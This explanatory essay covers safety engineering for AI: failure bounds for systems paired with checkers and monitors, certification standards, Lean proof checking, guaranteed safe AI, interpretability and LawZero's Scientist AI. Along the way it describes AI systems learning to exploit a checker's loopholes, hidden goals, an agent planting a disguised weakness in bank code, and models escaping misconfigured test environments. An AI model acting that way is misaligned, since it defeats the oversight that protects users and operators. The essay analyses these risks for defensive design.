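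Step 2 needs more care when A is an AI system trained to get its outputs past B. If B has a loophole, training may teach A to use it. A would then fail more often when B is imperfect, and multiplying the probabilities would no longer be valid. The system's failure probability would still be at most pB, apart from shared mistakes, because a perfect B stops everything it should. In the example, the bound rises from about one in 50,000 to about one in 100.

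### Monitors that act when they shouldn't

A second component that can stop the system can also stop it without cause. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this in their analysis of monitors, which watch a working system and raise an alarm if it becomes unsafe. They add the harm from both kinds of mistake:

harm per year ≤ S₁ × (M₁ + f × p₁) + S₂ × (M₂ + g × p₂)

In the first half, S₁ is the harm from one missed failure, f is how often the working system fails each year, and p₁ is the chance that the monitor has any fault that could make it miss a failure. In the second half, S₂ is the harm from one false alarm, g is how often a faulty monitor would raise one, and p₂ is the chance that the monitor has a fault that causes false alarms. M₁ and M₂ cover mistakes caused by parts that the system and the monitor share, such as sensors.

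Suppose a machine fails once every ten years at a cost of $100 million, an expected harm of $10 million a year. Its owner adds a monitor that has a one in 1,000 chance of a fault that could make it miss a failure. Ignoring any parts the monitor shares with the machine, this cuts the expected harm from missed failures to $10,000 a year. Suppose the monitor also has a one in 100 chance of a fault that would cause ten false alarms a year. If each false alarm costs $1 million, the expected harm from false alarms is $100,000 a year, which is ten times the harm from missed failures but still well worth accepting. If each costs $100 million, as it might on an aircraft, the expected harm from false alarms is $10 million a year, which cancels the benefit of the monitor.

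A monitor can cause harm even when it has no fault. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong design here, because implausible data was such a poor sign of a fault.

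Efforts to prevent false alarms can also block real warnings. In February 2005, two of the four engines on an Airbus A340 stopped on the way to London because the tanks feeding them were empty. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but a fault kept the fuel computer's commands from reaching the pumps. An independent device could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. They recommend taking the conditions to monitor directly from the argument for the whole system's safety, because in aircraft failures the mistake is often in the software's own specification.

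### Almost perfect is easier to support

Perfection is a difficult claim to support with tests. A long run without failures may mean that a program has no faults, or it may mean that it has one that hardly ever matters. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which means a probability of failure on demand below some very small number ε. If pB now stands for the chance that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

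P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

A reactor's protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. If ε is one in 10,000, a quasi-perfect system has about a 99 per cent chance of handling all 100 demands correctly, so its owner would probably never notice that it wasn't perfect.

But how much engineers can claim depends on ε. With pA at one in 1,000 and pB at one in 100, this ε gives a bound of about one in 9,000, compared with one in 100,000 for a possibly perfect B. An ε of one in a million gives a bound of about one in 90,000, but engineers need more evidence to support that claim.

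### How standards connect severity to evidence

Safety standards often use severity to decide how much evidence developers must produce. DO-178C, the main guidance on aircraft software, has five levels.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives that developers must meet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None on safety | 0 |

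The top levels differ by more than a count of their objectives would show. At Level A, developers must test the code more thoroughly, and someone other than the author has to check more of the work. The scheme also relies on engineers rating the severity of a failure correctly. If they rate it too low, as Boeing did with MCAS, they may collect too little evidence.

Not every part of a system has to meet the level required of the whole. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aircraft guidelines suggest that a Level C working component with a Level A monitor can meet the requirements for a Level A system. Sha gives the example of flight guidance software that is too complex to certify above Level C but sends steering commands to a Level A autopilot.

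ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from two international standards bodies, applies similar reasoning to AI. It has four broad levels for how people use the AI:

- **A:** it takes part in a safety function while the system is running.
- **B:** engineers use it only to develop the safety system.
- **C:** it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by causing more demands.
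- **D:** separation stops it from affecting the safety function.

The report also groups the technology into three classes by how well engineers can verify it. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs more than those standards, but engineers can identify the properties the AI must have and suitable ways to check them. For Class III, no adequate set of properties and methods is known.

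A neural network that drives the warehouse vehicle, with separate verified brakes, would be at usage level C, because the brakes have to respond to its bad commands. If the same network decided when to brake, it would be at level A. With the verified brakes, less depends on understanding the network, though it is no easier to understand. The standards bodies have since been working on a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to set requirements as well as give guidance.

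### Lean and machine-written proofs

Mathematics is one of the best settings for a simple checker. People and AI systems can write proofs in a programming language called Lean, which reduces each proof, however long or strange, to basic steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows the rules of logic. An AI model can write the proof by any method, including guesswork, because the kernel accepts only a complete chain of valid steps.

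If Lean's kernel accepts a proof and has no relevant bug, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any others the proof uses. Readers can use Lean to list those axioms and check for extra assumptions. Programmers have also written separate checkers for Lean proofs, which reduces reliance on one kernel.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone writes this in Lean but leaves out the condition that the numbers are positive. An AI model could then prove the statement false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, which would not show that Fermat's theorem is false.

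In Littlewood and Rushby's formula, a badly translated statement belongs in C. Suppose the kernel has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that could let a false proof through, and one statement in 50 is mistranslated. Even if the AI model finds every loophole in the kernel, mistranslation is 20 times as large a source of error. Readers should therefore spend most of their effort on the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

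In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. For the results with Lean proofs, mathematicians can concentrate on checking whether the formal statements match the claims in the manuscripts. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that the other results need ordinary expert review and that OpenAI said they could contain errors.

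### Checkers that have to see the world

Lean's kernel receives everything it needs as symbols, but a checker for a self-driving car needs the locations of pedestrians, which it has to get from sensors. The braking calculation is as easy as it was in the warehouse, but finding a pedestrian in a camera image usually takes a neural network, so the checker may contain the same kind of opaque component it is supposed to guard against. If the checker and the driving system use the same camera, fog can cause both to miss a pedestrian.

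Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a central difficulty for the guarded architectures they recommend. They want a system's safety to depend as little as possible on its AI, with simpler components around the AI to catch its failures. They contrast this approach with making the AI itself trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning and internal safeguards, and think most systems will need some of both.

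When a guard has to use AI to perceive its surroundings, Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding it with a simpler or different guard, and adding more until the outermost one is conventionally engineered. In a car, the outermost guard might be a radar that brakes for any large object ahead without identifying it. It would depend less on interpreting the scene than a pedestrian detector does, but it would probably brake for more harmless objects. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing the conditions in which the AI works into small, well-defined sets.

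An earlier safety-argument template by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) uses three separate guards to check the system's environment, its health and its behaviour. This separation helps when a system is working normally but in conditions its designers never intended, such as when a car trained in dry weather meets snow.

The danger from software agents and chatbots may have no simple definition. A checker can easily confirm that a payment is below $1,000, but no short formula describes every text that would help someone make a weapon. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) proposes blocking an agent's action whenever a required check fails or gives no answer, but warns that no rule for combining checks can make up for a missing check.

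### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal checking to AI systems that act in the world, using designs that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must produce a proof that people or other programs can check, showing that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

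The warehouse vehicle is a small example. Its braking formula is the world model, "never touch the wall" is the specification, and the comparison of distances is the proof. The programme aims to do this for much more capable systems, with AI helping to write the models and proofs.

Bloomfield and Rushby's objection, that the approach leaves out much of the work of finding hazards, applies mainly to the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson concentrates on the world model, arguing that nobody has models of the physical world, or measurements of its current state, detailed enough to support strong proofs about the most serious dangers. A proof that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would need a reliable model of the human body.

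Supporters can reply that a model can allow for a range of possibilities rather than predict everything. The warehouse engineers could assume that b is anywhere between 3 and 6. The vehicle would then stop safely on a wet floor too, but it would have to drive more slowly near walls. If the range were very wide, the verifier might be unable to approve any useful action.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed this work with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. In June 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby still described such proposals as speculative. AI systems have since become much better at writing formal proofs, which should make the verifier easier to build. People still need to decide what counts as harm and find evidence that the world model is accurate. The approach is therefore most promising for systems that engineers can already describe well, such as software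 and electricity grids.

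## Which property to rely on: the arithmetic and the arguments

Expected harm is the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its severity, so halving either one reduces expected harm by the same amount. The choice between them has to depend on other factors, such as what each reduction costs, how well engineers can check it, or whether the owner can recover from a bad outcome.

Suppose a company can choose between two payment tools and would use either one 10,000 times a year. The first is opaque and fails once in 10,000 uses, but an enforced limit caps each loss at $10,000. The second tool's engineers understand it well, and it fails once in a million uses, but it has no such limit and each failure costs $100 million.

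| | Capped tool | Well understood tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures per year, on average | 1 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss per year | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Chance of at least one failure in ten years | Almost 100% | About 10% |
| Loss if every use failed for a year | $100 million | $1 trillion |

The capped tool fails 100 times as often as the second, but its expected damage is a hundredth as large. To match that expected damage, the second tool would have to fail only once in 100 million uses. But an owner who judged by experience would probably pick the second, because after ten years the capped tool would have failed about ten times and the second most likely never.

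Different numbers would reverse the result. With a cap of $10 million per failure, the first tool would cause average losses of $10 million a year, ten times those of the second.

### What shifts the balance

The owner can measure a failure rate of one in 10,000 within a few years, because failures turn up. Testing alone would need about three million uses without a failure, or 300 years of service, to give good evidence for one in a million. The second tool's figure therefore has to rest partly on a safety argument, and the argument may be wrong. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the engineers have misunderstood the tool and that it really fails once in 10,000 uses. The expected loss is then

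0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $100 million = $10.9 million a year

and more than 90 per cent of it comes from the doubt.

Caps deserve the same suspicion. If there is a 1 per cent chance that nothing enforces the $10,000 limit, as nothing enforced Knight Capital's $2 million limit, and an uncapped failure costs $100 million, the expected loss rises by $1 million a year, which cancels the capped tool's advantage. The owner therefore has to be more than 99 per cent sure that the cap works. Still, a cap is much easier to check than a very low failure rate, which would take three centuries to confirm. In an afternoon, someone can try to send $10,001 by every known route and see whether the payment goes through, although this won't reveal a route that nobody has thought of.

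Heavy use makes both properties more valuable. At 10 million uses a year, the second tool would fail about ten times and lose $1 billion, while the capped tool would fail about 1,000 times and lose $10 million. Halving the capped tool's failure rate would save $5 million a year, compared with $5,000 at the original volume, although finding the fault costs the same at either volume. Understanding a tool therefore saves the most money when small failures are common, while a cap matters most when even one failure would be intolerable.

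Halving the severity of a failure and halving its likelihood also have different effects when the harm is irreversible. A company with $60 million in reserve can survive a loss of $50 million but not one of $100 million, so halving the severity saves it, while halving the likelihood only makes bankruptcy less probable. Cutting the annual chance of ruin from 1 per cent to half a per cent raises the company's chance of lasting a century from 37 to 61 per cent. But a company with $20 million would go bankrupt after either loss, so only the likelihood matters to it. A cap on losses helps against irreversible harm if it is low enough to make recovery possible.

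Caps can also cost too much. In the example, the cap saves $990,000 a year compared with the second tool. But if the company needs to make large payments and the cap costs it $2 million a year in lost business, the second tool is better on average, as long as the company could survive its one bad day. A cap also wouldn't help when a protective filter fails to act.

### Making the AI safe or using it safely

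Many engineers who work on safety-critical systems would rather put their effort into what surrounds an AI system than into the AI itself. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that requiring the AI to be safe is often a poor strategy because engineers would have to restrict which methods they use or how the model learns, and would lose some of the ability they wanted AI for.

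In their example, AI runs a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a smooth distance from the traffic ahead, while a separate collision-avoidance system uses radar and simple rules to brake. If the AI makes a mistake, the separate system brakes. The AI's mistakes then make the car brake too often, which is a problem of reliability, and reliability usually calls for much less evidence than safety does. The AI can even keep learning while in use, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the AI works internally.

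What a monitor checks affects how much of the AI's ability can be used. A monitor that checks each output will reject anything its rules don't classify as acceptable, including ideas better than those the rules allow. Winther and Fredriksen point out that many physical systems change slowly enough for a monitor to watch the system's state instead and step in only at the last moment. That gives the AI more freedom, but only where the monitor still has time to prevent the harm.

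Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) go further in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, calling the alignment of opaque AI systems (making them reliably behave as people intend) an intractable problem. They argue that a large language model has a huge number of defects, each of which very rarely causes a failure. Suppose a model has a million defects and each causes a failure once in a billion uses. The model then fails about once in 1,000 uses, and fixing 1,000 of the defects would lower that rate by only 0.1%.

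Neither paper is an argument against understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby would apply it to the guard instead of the AI.

The best reply is that such a guard may not exist for the systems that worry people most. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behaviour is hard to specify and check for a general agent doing office work. They expect that checking it will often take more AI, and they ask for AI checkers that are demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Demonstrating that reliability raises the same difficulties of understanding an opaque model. Winther and Fredriksen avoid the problem by discussing only physical systems, such as vehicles and industrial plants, where engineers can usually define an unsafe state.

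Bloomfield and Rushby also considered threats from superintelligent AI remote and urged policymakers to concentrate on systems only a little more capable than those of 2025. The case for external guards doesn't depend on this forecast, but it is weaker if the system can search for gaps in its guard. The models that reached real organisations from misconfigured test environments in 2026 are evidence for both sides, because they showed why outside limits are necessary and how easily people can set them up wrongly.

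### Limiting ability as well as access

Other proposals would limit a system's capabilities, so that less depends on the guard. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, part of a 2025 essay, the physicist Anthony Aguirre considers three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would keep developers from building systems that combine high levels of all three. He worries least about systems with only one, such as a program that bids on its own but can do little else, or the Go program AlphaGo, which is brilliant at one game. Systems with two are more useful and more dangerous, and he thinks they need a great deal of management.

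Aguirre also wants guarantees for any tool that acts on its own. He defines a guarantee as a probability of something happening, together with a reason to believe that number. This test is useful for both payment tools, because "one in a million" and "at most $10,000" each need an explanation of why they are true. He hopes mathematical proof will eventually supply the reasons, though in 2025 it could do so only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

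People can build a forbidden system out of permitted parts. Aguirre recommends composite systems that are general and highly capable as a whole, as long as no part comes close to having all three properties and people can monitor how the parts work together. Whether such a system stays under control depends on how its parts are connected. When researchers linked agents that each had CaMeL's protection, without changing them, the guarantee no longer held for the combined system.

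He accepts that his approach will delay some cures by holding back more powerful AI. He argues that people can still have those benefits after they learn how to build such systems safely, whereas a mistake made in a hurry may be permanent. He says the remaining tools are manageable "probably, in principle", and only while they stay about as powerful as the best systems of the time.

A related proposal, bounded AI, is to build systems that are strong enough to bring large benefits but too weak in at least one ability they would need to cause a catastrophe. A model for drug research, for instance, does not need the political and social knowledge that would help it manipulate people. Since nobody can be certain what level of ability is dangerous, the proposal also requires that people be able to notice harmful effects and interrupt the system before those effects spread. The means of interruption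 has to be better when the limit on ability is less certain.

Developers can limit the damage a tool can do only in fields where they know what could go wrong. They can't do this for the automation of AI safety research as a whole, although they may be able to for parts of it if people can check the results. The harder problem is that some abilities are both useful and dangerous. A tool that finds security holes for software owners to patch would also be useful to attackers. Limiting its ability would make it worse at protection, so the tool's owners have to control who uses it and what happens to its findings.

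### Whether to aim for understanding

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the opposite case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), which traces many of the risks of AI to our inability to see why a model does what it does. Companies can put filters on a model, but they discover a way around them only when someone tries it. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all such methods systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. Amodei also expects better interpretability to help engineers "set bounds on the range of possible errors". If he is right, understanding a model would reduce the severity of failures too, because engineers would know which ones they could rule out.

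As evidence of progress, Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but those teams knew there was a fault to find.

Amodei would bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems by 2027. Detecting most problems can still leave a large expected loss. If a scan let engineers remove 90 per cent of the second payment tool's failures, its expected loss would fall from $1 million to $100,000 a year, still ten times the capped tool's. They would have to remove 99 per cent to match the capped tool.

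Timing is the other weakness. In the same essay, he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If so, the most powerful systems could arrive years before the means to examine them. He concluded that more people should work on interpretability and that governments should use export controls to gain time. One could also conclude that developers need limits that work on opaque systems in the meantime.

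Even full knowledge of a system's mechanism may not be enough to predict what it will do. A programmer can know every line of a chess program and still be unable to predict its moves, because anyone who could predict them would play as well as the program. An AI system that plans much better than people would be as hard to predict in every field it worked in. It might consider options that no person would think of, or rely on facts that its overseers don't know. Opacity would add to the problem, but the basic difficulty would be the difference in ability.

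But the same programmer can be sure that the program will never move a bishop along a row. Safety often depends on a limited property like this, such as those that researchers proved for the ACAS Xu networks. Relying on such a property works best for a narrow tool whose harmful outputs people can describe in advance. It helps less with a general planner, because "never does anything that leads to a disaster" is much harder to write down than a rule about bishops.

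### Keeping the knowledge and removing the goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposes a system that has broad knowledge and is not fully understood. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing this system, called Scientist AI. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero divide agency into three parts: affordances (the ways a system can act on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want to limit affordances and goal-directedness and increase intelligence.

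Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design:

1. Software labels the training material so that "someone claimed X" is distinct from "X is true". The system can then treat human writing as evidence to explain and not as behaviour to copy.
2. Developers train a predictor to estimate how probable a statement is, given that evidence.
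3. The training never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world as a result of its answers, so it has no incentive to influence events.
4. Before an answer or action goes out, separate code asks the predictor how far it would raise the odds of harm, and withholds it if the increase is above a set limit.

Suppose the chance of a certain harm is one in a million if the system gives no answer and one in 10,000 if it does. The answer multiplies the odds by about 100, so a tenfold limit would block it.

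The safety argument is that serious harm is unlikely because the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a disaster requires 20 such underestimates, each with a one in ten chance of happening by accident. If they are independent, the chance of all 20 is one in 10^20. (The numbers are invented, and the actual proof is more general.) The multiplication is invalid if a single cause can produce all 20 errors. A hidden goal could do this, which is why the third step matters so much.

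Missing knowledge could be another cause of failure. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, and they measure safety against the best prediction the evidence supports, not against the truth. This exclusion is serious for a guardrail because if nothing in the training data suggests that a compound is poisonous, even an honest predictor will rate a request for it as low-risk and let it through. The proof sets no limit on how often the guardrail fails to act for this reason.

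LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other, not trading off. This may be true of hidden goals, because the errors that deception would require also make predictions worse. But the guardrail still has a threshold, and its owner has to weigh missed harm against needless refusals, as with any other filter. LawZero also says its formal argument rests on assumptions, and it has proposed experiments to test them.

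The case for Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for the labelling software in the first step but don't supply a complete algorithm. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI's first job will be to block harmful actions by other companies' systems. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million from the two governments will pay for more researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin.

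### Whether restricted tools lose to agents

All these restrictions face a commercial objection. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern replies to Karnofsky's proposal with one argument about money and another about intelligence.

People want results rather than advice. A tool that needs a person to approve each action is also slow. If the person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process. The person may not add much, either. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, human judgement was once a great advantage. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move.

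The second argument is that agents also become better at answering questions. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next or how long to think will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also answer without acting, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool if it has enough data to tell when acting doesn't help.

Bengio agrees about the pressure. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling the drive to automate work and cut costs "irresistible". *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, adds that AI companies are deliberately making their systems into agents because users want agents and building them makes business sense.

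These arguments support a weaker claim than Gwern's title. An agent that earns more than a tool may also cause larger losses, and a buyer who has to pay for those losses will subtract them from the earnings. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Much of an AI system's ability can also come from training it to predict fixed data, so a company may build one powerful predictor and use it in both tools and agents.

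The economic argument mostly doesn't apply to protective tools, because they don't compete with the systems they protect. A filter doesn't have to write better software than the agent it screens, since the owner buys both. Competition still discourages the use of protective tools, because they add delay, use computing power and refuse some harmless requests. When Anthropic made its classifiers much cheaper to run, it removed much of the commercial reason to do without them.

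Competition can still lead a company to drop a cheap filter if the harm falls on other people. Suppose a filter costs a company $2 million a year and prevents $10 million of harm, of which the company would bear only a tenth. The filter prevents five times as much harm as it costs, but the company would save a net $1 million a year by switching it off. Liability or regulation could change this incentive, but a better filter would not, unless it were also much cheaper.

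The argument about intelligence applies more directly to protective tools. A tool that can investigate, perhaps by running a suspicious program on an isolated machine or requesting more records, will probably catch more than one that can only read what it receives, so its owners will want to give it those powers. But each power widens the tool's interface and lets its mistakes do more damage, as happened with CrowdStrike's sensor.

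### Whether a narrow guard is capable enough

A cheap, well-understood and tightly restricted tool might still not be good enough for the job. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that the guard must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. If this is true of every guard, narrow tools can't protect anyone from an AI system of much greater general ability.

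Not every guard has to be as capable as the system it constrains. A spending limit works however capable the system is, and Lean's kernel can check proofs it could never have found. In both cases, people have been able to specify exactly what is acceptable. A narrow tool can also be extremely good at its own task. Aguirre notes that many narrow systems already outperform people, although they may have exploitable weaknesses, as KataGo does.

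The three protective jobs mentioned at the start differ greatly in this respect. Screening DNA orders against a list of known dangerous sequences takes little general intelligence. Recognising a new sequence with a dangerous function is harder, but a specialised biological model might do it without any knowledge of law, finance or human psychology. A scanner for security holes needs a lot of programming knowledge, and for some kinds of hole it can be a conventional program that engineers understand completely.

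Watching a highly capable agent is the hardest task for a guard. Suppose the agent writes software for a bank and hides a weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake. To catch it, the guard has to understand the code, the bank's systems and how somebody could later use the weakness, which takes nearly as much knowledge as the agent has. Developers would probably build such a guard by fine-tuning a general language model, so only its task would be narrow.

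The bank could instead narrow the agent's job until a simpler guard is good enough. It might accept only small changes, or only code that comes with a proof of certain security properties. The guard would then not need to be very intelligent, but the agent could do less of the work the bank wanted it for.
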